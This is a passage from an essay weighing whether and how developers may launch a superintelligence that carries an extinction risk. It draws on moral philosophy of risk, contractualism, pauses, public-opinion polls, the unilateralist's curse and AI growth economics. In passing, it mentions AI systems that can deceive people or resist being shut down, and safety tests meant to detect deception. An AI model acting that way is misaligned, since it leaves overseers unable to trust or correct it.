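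Another approach is to judge risky actions by what actually happens. According to a review in Jotwell, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that a person's duty depends on the actual facts, even if nobody could know them until afterwards. On that view, a company that took the shared gamble would have acted wrongly if everyone died and permissibly if everyone lived. This doesn't help the company decide, and it excuses recklessness that happens to end well. In the encyclopedia's example, an engineer sends a heavy load over a weak bridge with a 50 per cent chance of collapsing. Most people would blame the engineer even if the bridge held.

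The legal philosopher John Oberdiek, whose book the review covers, rejects Thomson's view. He thinks a person must take reasonable care to find out the relevant facts before acting, and then act as a reasonable person with that knowledge would. Under this standard, a company could wrong people by launching a system it had barely examined, even if the system turned out to be safe.

### Risks that people exchange

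Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and looks for the conditions that override it. He rejects the condition that total benefit exceed total risk, because it would let a factory poison its neighbours to enrich people elsewhere. He also can't require that each risk benefit the person who bears it, since a stranger's car journey does nothing for the pedestrians along the route. But the pedestrians may drive too, so everyone gains from a system in which people put one another at risk. People can also exchange different risks, as when you live near a factory whose products I use and I live near one that supplies you.

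Such a system could still treat some people badly. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives safely and comfortably. He therefore accepts imposing a risk on someone only if the risk is part of an equitable system of exchanged risks that leaves that person better off.

The list fails this test, because the people on it lose everything and gain nothing. If Bostrom's figures are right, the lottery and the shared gamble both work to everyone's advantage beforehand, since each person exchanges 40 years of life for an average of 1,260. Whether either is equitable is much less clear. Drivers impose risks on one another, but a handful of companies would impose this risk on everybody else. Their staff would share the danger, but Bostrom notes that people who join a successful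 launch might also get a disproportionate share of the profits and glory.

The advantage also depends on who gets the treatment. A farmer who could never obtain the new medicine would face a 10 per cent chance of losing 40 years, or four years on average, in return for little or nothing. To satisfy Hansson, a developer would need a guarantee before the launch, from someone able to honour it, that everyone would share in the longer lives, and no company can give such a guarantee today.

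### What people would agree to

Nobody can ask everyone, so some philosophers ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. The economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing a society without knowing who they would be in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave each of them an equal chance of being in any position, so if a fifth of the population will be migrant workers, everyone has a 20 per cent chance of being one. Harsanyi concluded that they would choose the society with the highest expected wellbeing.

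Harsanyi's people would find all three launches equally good. They don't know who they will be, so each has a 10 per cent chance of being on the list, the same risk as in the lottery. This reasoning suits the average-based models of Jones and Bostrom, but it leaves out what makes the list so objectionable, which is that the people on it know they are on it.

Real people also know their age and state of health. A healthy student and a dying patient would have to forget the difference between them before they could agree on a launch. If the people behind the veil could be cautious, as Buchak recommends for anyone choosing on behalf of others, they might refuse a gamble that Harsanyi's people would accept. The encyclopedia expresses doubt that such thought experiments help with actual risks, and Wong adds the more basic objection that an agreement nobody made does not bind anyone. If the conditions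 are fair, their fairness justifies the decision without the imaginary agreement.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends contractualism, the view that an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, even if nobody has actually agreed to them. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so a billion small conveniences cannot outweigh one person's death.

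James Lenman's *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008) considers why people might accept the risk of a harm that nobody may inflict on them directly. For example, a town may let ambulances speed even though they will occasionally hit someone, but it may not kill a pedestrian to pay for an ambulance. The shared gamble resembles letting ambulances speed, while the list looks more like killing some people to benefit others. But Lenman finds it hard to say what makes a harm direct, especially for people who doubt that the difference between intending and foreseeing a death matters. A developer that knew its system would kill 800 million people could hardly defend itself by saying that it did not intend their deaths.

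Contractualists also disagree about whether to assess people's objections by each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen (the ex ante view) or by how people end up (the ex post view).

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a limp. Another would leave 999,000 healthy but fail to save the other 1,000. If doctors know which children the second vaccine won't save, those children have an overwhelming objection to it. If every child has the same one-in-a-thousand risk, Frick thinks the second vaccine is justifiable to each of them, because it gives each child better prospects than the first.

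On this view, the lottery and the shared gamble are equally acceptable, and only the list is unacceptable. Critics object that the view puts too much weight on knowing who the victims are. If a superintelligence would kill everyone with a certain gene, a company with a list of the carriers could not justify the launch to them, but it might be able to if it had never tested anyone.

The ex ante view can also require choosing an option that is expected to kill more people. Hansson describes a gas leak that one repairman can fix at a 90 per cent risk to his life. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. The repairman has the strongest objection, so an ex ante contractualist would release the gas, even though this would kill ten people on average instead of 0.9. Many people would agree that nobody may order the repairman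 in, but they are then giving a fair spread of risk priority over the number of lives saved.

Korbinian Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view has consequences most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that contractualists should judge risks ex post instead. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why people who are eventually harmed deserve reasonable compensation.

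Ex post, the lottery is much closer to the list, because 800 million people are certain to die in both. The shared gamble has a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody, in which case nobody will have that objection. An ex post contractualist who takes account of that chance may therefore be more lenient towards a gamble with extinction than towards a road that will almost certainly kill a few people. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view but acknowledges that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities that, like the road, are almost certain to kill someone.

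*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third option, which is to discount people's objections only for the objective chance that the harm won't happen, and not for our ignorance. If a finished AI system's goals are already fixed and would lead it to kill everyone, the objective risk might be close to 100 per cent even though its developers put it at 10 per cent. Everyone alive would then have an objection to the launch at almost full strength. The developers could not know this, but they would have a strong reason to study the system's goals before launching it.

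### Whether the three launches really are equivalent

Economists who study fairness can measure the difference between a shared gamble and a lottery. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) recommends first valuing each possible outcome, with a deduction for inequality, and then averaging those values. The value of an unequal outcome is the amount that would be equally good if everyone received it.

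As an illustration, suppose the value of a life is the square root of its remaining years. In the lottery, 90 per cent of people get 1,400 years and the rest get none. The average square root is about 33.7, which is equivalent to everyone getting 1,134 years. The shared gamble leaves everybody equal whatever happens, so nothing is deducted for inequality and its value is 0.9 × 1,400, or 1,260 years. People who dislike unequal outcomes should therefore prefer the gamble to the lottery. But both values are far above 40 years, so a dislike of inequality gives them little reason to refuse either launch if Bostrom's figures are right.

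People who care about humanity's survival should prefer the lottery, because 7.2 billion people would always be left to carry on. A participant in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper used this comparison to object to his simplest model. If the model's 97 per cent limit is read as a share of people killed, it would be worthwhile to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. The participant expected nearly everyone to find that deal reprehensible. Yet the gamble in Bostrom's model is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because it would probably leave no survivors. The same problem arises in the timing models, where a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year is still about 32 per cent at the best launch date.

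Bostrom replied that the 97 per cent limit shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never meant it as a limit on acceptable risk. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, and that a lottery would give people very unequal outcomes even if their chances were equal.

His second point is good. Much of the horror of the lottery comes from sacrificing some people for the benefit of others, which does not happen in the shared gamble, so the objection does not prove that the gamble is as bad as mass killing. It does show that treating the catastrophe probability as a share of people killed ignores both how people die and the future that survivors would have. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress is more useful to a government that leaves companies alone than to the company that launches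 the system.

### Nobody asks the people who die during a pause

A government that pauses AI also acts without everyone's permission. If superintelligence could end death from disease and ageing, each year of delay would lead to up to 62 million deaths among people who never agreed to wait. If everyone had a veto, a single cancer patient could block the pause.

Häggström's taxi example leaves this out, because the passengers can safely wait for the bridge to close. Suppose instead that one of your relatives is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. A 1 per cent risk might now seem worth taking, and a driver who waited would also be making a choice about someone's life. The healthy passengers would still have a say in whether to cross, along with the patient.

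The patient's case is especially strong on the ex ante view, which favours whoever has the strongest individual claim. Suppose one person is a woman with one year to live and the other is a healthy ten-year-old. Launching now carries a 10 per cent risk, and waiting ten years would reduce it to about 3.5 per cent. An immediate launch gives each of them a life expectancy of 1,260 years. Waiting adds about 100 years to the child's, but reduces the woman's by about 1,260, to one year. If we compare only these claims, the launch should go ahead now. The woman would have the stronger claim at any starting risk up to about 60 per cent.

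This calculation is a serious challenge to anyone who opposes a launch only because it would be unfair to some individuals. Bostrom extends the point to groups, since the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, therefore have a further reason to favour an earlier date.

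The conclusion would be weaker if, as some people think, dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, an 80-year-old patient would have almost no claim to a launch. But a 30-year-old with a fatal disease could still gain 36 years on average, compared with about four for the child who would benefit from waiting. Bostrom rejects the view, partly because superintelligence might remove the illness and loneliness that old age now brings.

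### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

Supporters of a pause can reply that a launch would kill people, whereas a pause would only fail to save them. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant said that a cancer patient can sue a factory whose pollution caused the disease, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. Another compared a pause to a gunman stopping a surgeon, because a pause, unlike a retirement, would use force against people willing to develop the cure.

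Both are partly right. Someone who holds back a lifeguard is responsible if the swimmer drowns, so preventing a rescue can be as bad as killing. But if the lifeguard can only reach the swimmer by driving a speedboat through a crowd of other swimmers, a bystander may stop the boat. The drowning person has a claim to be rescued, but that claim doesn't justify unlimited harm to the people in between. A pause on superintelligence is like stopping the speedboat, because launching a superintelligence might bring the cure but could also kill people who had not agreed to the launch.

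This defence has limits, since we let ambulances endanger pedestrians slightly. The size of the risk therefore matters, and a rough count of deaths shows how much the defence depends on the distinction. Assume that a successful launch would immediately end all deaths, which strongly favours the case for speed, and that a year of safety work cuts the risk by a tenth.

- If the risk is now 10 per cent, waiting a year reduces it by one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives on average. Launching now would save about 56 million of the people who would otherwise die that year. Waiting is better even if the two kinds of death count equally.
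- If the risk is now 2 per cent, waiting saves 16 million lives on average and launching now saves about 61 million. Waiting is then right only if causing a death is about four times as bad as failing to prevent one.

Many people would accept a ratio of four, since few of us would kill one person to save two, or even five. But as the risk fell, the ratio would have to keep rising to justify continuing the pause, and at some point the people waiting for a cure would have the better case. The distinction between killing people and failing to save them can justify a longer pause than a simple count of lives would, but not a pause that continues however safe the technology becomes.

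A pause is also easier to justify to the dying if it delays only what is dangerous. Hendrycks proposes a halt that allows work on narrow medical AI, which would give patients some of the help they might have had from superintelligence. A government that stopped that work too would be blocking a rescue that endangered nobody else, so the speedboat example would not justify its decision.

### Children and people not yet born

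About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. In medicine, parents consent for young children but are supposed to choose what is best for the child. They may agree to a dangerous operation on a dying daughter, but not on a healthy daughter just to help somebody else.

Applied to AI, this standard leads to different decisions for different children. On Bostrom's figures, even a healthy ten-year-old does better with an immediate launch at a 10 per cent risk than with no launch. But the child does better still by waiting, so a parent acting only for that child would not agree to launch now. The parent of a child with a fatal disease might agree. Anyone deciding for all children would have to choose between a modest gain in safety for the healthy ones, who are far more numerous, and the dying children's only chance of survival.

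People who are not yet born cannot consent or appoint anyone to consent for them. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, examines a similar argument against heritable genetic changes. He finds the appeal to future people's consent confused and concludes that informed consent gives no reason to restrict such changes. The same reasoning counts against using future people's missing consent to oppose a launch. Nobody consents to the world they are born into, and that would also be true of a world shaped by a pause.

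The interests of people not yet born can still matter. In Parfit's example, a lazy technician skips a check on nuclear waste, which later kills people who could not have consented when he skipped it. He wronged them, and their inability to consent does not excuse him. A developer that left a dangerous system for the next generation to deal with would have no better excuse. This reasoning covers only people who will actually live. Counting the loss of the generations that extinction would prevent also requires the impersonal view, which holds that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no one.

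## What would count as public approval

Nobody can get the consent of 8 billion people one by one, so the usual substitute is a collective decision that also binds those who disagree. The 2025 statement against superintelligence requires strong public support but does not specify whose. Häggström asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Developers could also seek approval from the governments of the leading countries, from voters in one country, or from a citizens' assembly.

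### Who each procedure leaves out

An agreement between the governments of the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, would be the simplest to arrange. But the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, so its approval is weak evidence of theirs.

Only some people can vote in an election, and they have to choose between parties on dozens of issues at once. Donald Trump won the presidency in 2024 with about 77 million votes, just under 1 per cent of the world's population, and few of those voters were thinking about superintelligence. Voters may not trust any party on the subject. In a September poll by the AP-NORC research centre, 23 per cent of American adults said they trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent said the Republicans, and 39 per cent said neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults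 think AI is developing too fast*).

A referendum lets people vote on one issue separately from others. In 1978, Austrians voted on whether to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. They rejected it by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, and it never opened. Voters can therefore stop an expensive technology even after it has been built. But Czechoslovaks living near the border, whom an accident might have harmed, had no vote, and neither did children.

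A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen largely by lottery, who hear evidence on a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair helped bring about the 2018 referendum that legalised abortion. In 2021, a Global Assembly of 100 people discussed climate change. A 100-person assembly with seats in proportion to world population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans.

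Members of an assembly learn far more than most voters, but everyone else has to trust the lottery and whoever picks the expert witnesses. People who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who chose to attend an event at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment, ten times the median among AI researchers. It attributes the gap partly to self-selection. An assembly's organisers could reduce this problem by choosing members who match the population in their existing views on AI as well as in age and education.

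Häggström's worldwide majority would include every country, but it would still overrule a minority. If two-thirds of the world approved a launch, about 2.7 billion people would not have approved it. If two-thirds refused, the overruled minority might include many of the patients with the most to gain. No institution can hold a worldwide vote, so a representative survey would be the nearest practical substitute. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* drew on interviews in 159 countries, but only with people who use Claude, and people who have never used AI would face the same risk of extinction.

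### Whether one country can decide for the rest

Voters have authority over one another partly because they live under the same laws and can replace the government that makes those laws. American voters can authorise their government to tax Americans, but it is hard to see how they could authorise a company to risk the lives of Nigerians.

Some political theorists think everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The usual objection is that nearly every national policy affects somebody abroad, so everybody would have to vote on everything. That objection is weak for a decision to build superintelligence, because few other decisions could kill everyone on Earth. A country that decides alone not to build it may delay cures for people abroad, but it does not expose them to a new danger.

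In the online discussion of his paper on timing, Bostrom pointed out that his model counts everyone alive, whereas voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries and usually give little weight to people not yet conceived. A critic replied that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that almost any politician would consider human extinction terrible even if everyone now alive died happy. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on such things than on amenities for the present population.

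Bostrom is probably right about how governments behave, but that doesn't justify leaving the decision to one government. Americans and Nigerians would face the same risk from a launch, but Americans might get the new medicines years earlier. If American voters considered only their own prospects, they could therefore accept a risk that isn't worth taking for Nigerians.

International law already limits what a country may do to its neighbours. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged land in the United States. Canadian approval of the smelter would not have been a defence.

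In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states also have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They derive this duty by combining the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, with the right to life, which they think requires governments to protect people from threats, including those of unknown probability. In their view, existing rules such as the European Union's AI Act do not directly address extinction.

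The argument faces serious obstacles. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States denies that the treaty binds it outside its own territory. This makes the duty hardest to establish for the two countries where it matters most. The duty also wouldn't settle whether a government should require tests, a pause or a ban. But if it exists and extends to people abroad, a government's own voters cannot waive it.

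### When the most optimistic company decides for everyone

At present, a company might be able to launch a superintelligence without any collective decision. Suppose five companies could each launch one, and each would do so if it thought the risk was below 5 per cent. They estimate the risk at 2, 8, 15, 20 and 40 per cent. The first company launches, although the average estimate is 17 per cent and the other four think a launch is too dangerous.

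Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, even if none of them is selfish or reckless. That actor is likely to be the one who has underestimated the danger most.

The risk of a mistaken launch grows with the number of companies able to launch. Suppose a launch would be a mistake, and each company independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. With five companies, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. With ten, it is about 89 per cent. If companies rely on the same research, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance will rise less steeply with each added company.

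A company can reduce the problem by treating its rivals' reluctance as evidence that its own estimate is too low. The companies could also agree to follow a vote, and the number of votes they required would matter:

| Votes needed from five companies | Chance of approving a bad launch | Chance of blocking a good launch |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | Under 0.1% |
| Three | 6% | 6% |
| Four | 0.7% | 26% |
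| Five | Under 0.1% | 67% |

The last column assumes that each company also has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a good launch. Giving every company a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic company then decides. Requiring more than a bare majority makes sense because people can reverse a refusal but not an extinction. This supports Häggström's demand for a solid majority over both letting any company launch on its own and requiring all of them to agree. A vote among companies would still not be public approval, because the companies share a financial interest in launching.

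### What Americans tell pollsters

No published survey appears to measure whether people would accept a stated chance of extinction in exchange for a stated benefit of superintelligence. Häggström's guess that people would refuse such a trade and Decker's guess that they would accept it are therefore untested.

The nearest thing to a measure of public approval is a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, which asked about benefits and risks separately. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 58 per cent thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 per cent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. Many people must have agreed with both, but their answers don't show which reason mattered more to them.

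Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the same survey's results on policy. A year later, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked a new sample about superintelligence, as Mousicos reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026). Other polls include AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and a 2026 poll about a bill to ban superintelligence, reported by Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

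| Source | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |
| Bryson Gillette | The same 2,000 adults | How to develop superhuman AI | 64% want to wait for proof of safety or never build it, including 30% who say never |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% want one |
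| Labow | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters, September 2026 | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |
| Common Dreams | Voters, September 2026 | A bill to ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |

The AP-NORC poll that Labow reports is probably the most reliable, because the centre selects its panel by random sampling and has no position on AI to promote. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a halt, but its survey produced a similar headline figure. Only 5 per cent of its respondents wanted developers to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

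Support for a ban is less clear. In 2025, only 30 per cent said nobody should ever build superhuman AI, but 68 per cent supported the bill in 2026. Opposition may have grown as AI advanced, but people may also support a ban because a later law could lift it. A poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

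### How the question changes the answer

In 2023, the polling company YouGov tested three ways of asking about a six-month pause. One version told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for it, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Support ranged from 58 to 61 per cent across the three. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used more neutral wording and found 51 per cent support. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll described government oversight of AI in several ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. Wording can therefore turn a narrow majority into a large one, though a clear majority supported oversight in every version.

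Support for slowing AI can look lower when people have to choose among measures. Anthropic (2026) reported a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted in November and December 2025, in which people picked the three measures they thought would best ensure AI develops in humanity's interest. Only 27 per cent picked slowing development for safety, compared with 47 per cent for making companies legally liable for harm and 44 per cent for putting safety before growth. In the Future of Life Institute's survey weeks earlier, 64 per cent had supported an immediate pause. People who support a pause when asked about it alone may still care more about other measures.

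People can also support several policies at once. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause, so at least 37 per cent must have supported both. Some may have wanted a pause first and regulated development afterwards, but others may simply have been expressing unease.

Opinions about AI's effects are mixed too. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 57 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, yet optimists about its future slightly outnumbered pessimists. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, only 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years, but 57 per cent expected a positive effect on medical research. The same person may therefore answer quite differently if a question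 mentions cures than if it mentions social upheaval.

A better survey would ask people whether they would accept a specific trade-off. Researchers could tell some people that a launch had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and tell others 1 or 10 per cent, while offering all of them the same gain, such as a halved death rate. The risk at which support fell below half would be a rough public equivalent of Aaronson's Faust parameter. The researchers would have to present the risk in several formats, since people's estimates of extinction risk change drastically when they answer in odds instead of percentages. They should also ask about general attitudes to risk, because *Support for AI Development* (2024) found that people more willing to take risks were more likely to support developing AI further.

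### Whether the public knows enough

Approval means little if people do not understand what they are approving. In an October 2025 YouGov poll reported by Android Central, 61 per cent of Americans thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence. People who doubt that superintelligence will ever exist have had little reason to consider whether anyone should build it.

But more knowledge does not seem to produce more enthusiasm. Bryson Gillette scored people on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Of the high scorers, 79 per cent considered possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to see curing diseases as a good reason to build expert-level AI (91 per cent, compared with 68 per cent). The scoring weakens this evidence, because people gained points for recognising that AI can deceive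 people or resist being shut down, so the high scorers were partly selected for already knowing about the dangers.

In the same survey, 52 per cent of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in any other group Bryson Gillette lists. They may know something other people don't, or their jobs may influence their judgement. The 2,000 adults surveyed probably included few AI workers, so the figure is imprecise.

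*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the public with the staff of one developer, Anthropic. 91 per cent of staff but only 39 per cent of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff expect it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. The two groups disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

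A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), says that 10,980 American adults and 1,334 staff took part in August. When the researchers put each group's answers into an economic model, the median result for American economic growth in 2030 was 5.4 per cent from the public's answers and 17.1 per cent from the staff's.

In an earlier model by Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study, the highest acceptable yearly extinction risk at today's incomes is a sixth of the growth rate. That is 0.9 per cent using the public's growth figure and nearly 3 per cent using the staff's. Two groups with identical values could therefore disagree about a launch because they expect different gains. But if the staff are right about how fast AI will advance, the public may be underestimating its dangers as well as its benefits.

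### What developers' knowledge and money should count for

Developers' knowledge should carry weight on factual questions, such as what a model can do and whether a safety test would detect deception. But it gives them no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept, just as a doctor's expertise does not replace the patient's consent.

The financial stake of people at AI companies is a good reason not to let them judge their own case, though it does not make their claims false. What they say against their own interests generally deserves more weight. When Anthropic's Hubinger warns of extinction, he is harder to dismiss than an executive who says his company's model is safe. But even a warning can help a company if it makes the product sound powerful or leads to rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

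Most Americans do not want developers to have the final say. In Anthropic's survey, 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. Independent experts were trusted most, at 43 per cent, while the federal government and international bodies each got 20 per cent. No institution had the trust of a majority, so a launch approved by any one of them would still lack the confidence of most Americans. Nobody has surveyed people in the rest of the world on this question.

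## What widely shared abundance depends on

People who accept a risk of extinction in exchange for cures and higher incomes are relying on those gains reaching them. For that to happen, AI has to raise output across the economy. People need a claim on that output if they can no longer earn a share through work, and governments need a reason to honour the claim. Countries without a leading AI company also have to get a share.

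### What the companies' leaders promise

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most detailed promise in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the 5 to 10 years after AI becomes smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He guesses that biology would make 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in that time. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, and cancer deaths might fall by 95 per cent or more. He thinks the human lifespan could double to about 150.

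Amodei is less confident about incomes. In his "dream scenario", the economies of poor countries would grow by 20 per cent a year, but he does not expect this to happen by default.

Elon Musk predicts that robots will produce so much that everyone will have a "universal high income" (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*). He expects a billion humanoid robots no later than the next decade, though Fore notes that he has made similar predictions for years and kept postponing the date. At the White House on 29 September, Musk said that superintelligence and robots would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone in the room had. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, points out that this would take cheap and reliable robots, plentiful energy and a way of distributing the results, none of which anyone has shown to work on that scale.

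Sam Altman disagrees with Musk about money and expects it still to matter in ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026). In an interview quoted in Rajan's *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (2026), Altman says he would rather give people an ownership share in what AI creates than a basic income. Altman's view of money is more plausible than Musk's, because even if robots build houses for almost nothing, they cannot make more land in central London, and people will need some way to decide who lives there.

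Altman has also compared the coming period to the Renaissance. In *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, Koopman (2026) objects that this could mean a future of elite patronage, and would prefer another Industrial Revolution, with widespread prosperity. But the gains of the Industrial Revolution took a long time to spread. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 per cent.

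### The tasks that hold growth back

Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times as productive. American income per person has kept growing by about 2 per cent a year over that period. At that rate, output per person takes 116 years to rise tenfold, compared with 24 years at 10 per cent and about nine at 30 per cent.

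In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model that explains why better machines may not speed up growth. Production consists of many tasks, and plenty of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. A hospital with perfect diagnoses still needs someone to operate. How easily one task can replace another depends on a number called σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 in their model. If σ is one half, total output Y depends on the output y of each task in a simple way:

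1/Y = the average of 1/y over all tasks

Suppose total output equals 1 divided by the average of 1/y, where y is the output of each task, and every task starts with an output of 1. If AI then makes the output of half the tasks unlimited, the average falls from 1 to 0.5, so total output only doubles. For total output to rise tenfold, AI would have to do the same for 90 per cent of tasks. If all workers could move at once to the tasks that remain, automating about 68 per cent would be enough. But moving can take years of retraining, as it would for a programmer who becomes a nurse.

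The model also explains why large gains in one industry can be hard to see in national figures. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, estimated that AI had already raised productivity in software by 25 per cent. Software makes up roughly 2 per cent of American output, so that gain adds only about 0.5 per cent to total output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Machines improve much faster than people do, so the main benefit comes from handing more tasks to machines. Their model projects that if AI continues the historical pattern, growth will reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until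 around 2060, when the last tasks that depend on people have been automated.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers is about these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti assume automation will come too late. Their fastest scenario has growth of 13 per cent a year by 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent.

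This year's advances in mathematics make it more likely that AI will soon take over most mental work. They are much weaker evidence that it will soon take over building, farming and nursing, because automating those requires robots. A tenfold rise in output within a decade would require automating both kinds of work, so it is possible but a poor basis for planning.

Medicine has its own bottlenecks. If a drug takes five years to find and seven to test in patients, an AI that made the search instantaneous would only cut the wait from 12 years to seven. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. Amodei thinks an excellent drug could go from start to finish in about a year.

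That is a good answer for a drug that quickly cures an infection or shrinks a tumour. It is weaker for ageing, because nobody can see within a year whether a treatment lets people live to 150. Amodei hopes researchers will find biological markers that reliably show how fast someone is ageing, and he concedes that people might double the human lifespan without knowing it for some time.

### Who has a claim on the output

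The bottlenecks that slow growth also protect wages. In the model by Aghion and his co-authors, workers can keep about two-thirds of national income even as machines take over nearly every task, because the few tasks left to people are scarce and essential. Amodei makes a similar point about single jobs. If AI does 90 per cent of a job, the person who does the other 10 per cent becomes far more productive, and may earn more. But growth is fastest when the last bottlenecks disappear, and workers then lose this protection. So in the future with the most wealth to share, most people may have no labour that anyone will pay for.

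Suppose a country produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them as wages, so its labour share is 60 per cent. AI then raises output tenfold to 1,000, while the labour share falls to 5 per cent. Total wages fall to 50, while the income of the owners of capital, such as shares, land and machines, rises from 40 to 950. If the labour share had fallen only to 30 per cent, total wages would have risen fivefold to 300. Total wages can rise while the labour share falls, as long as output grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. In this example, they rise if the labour share stays above 6 per cent.

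Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), found that wages could either rise or collapse as automation advances. Wages can rise forever if people can always find more complex tasks that machines have not yet mastered, and automation is slow enough. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, wages collapse once machines reach that limit. They can fall earlier if automation releases workers faster than investors build new capital for them to work with.

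Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can do all valuable work. A person's wage then settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace them. That might be a decent wage, but it stops rising while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. This result is less alarming than the worked example for people who care mainly about their own living standards, but just as alarming for those who care about who holds power.

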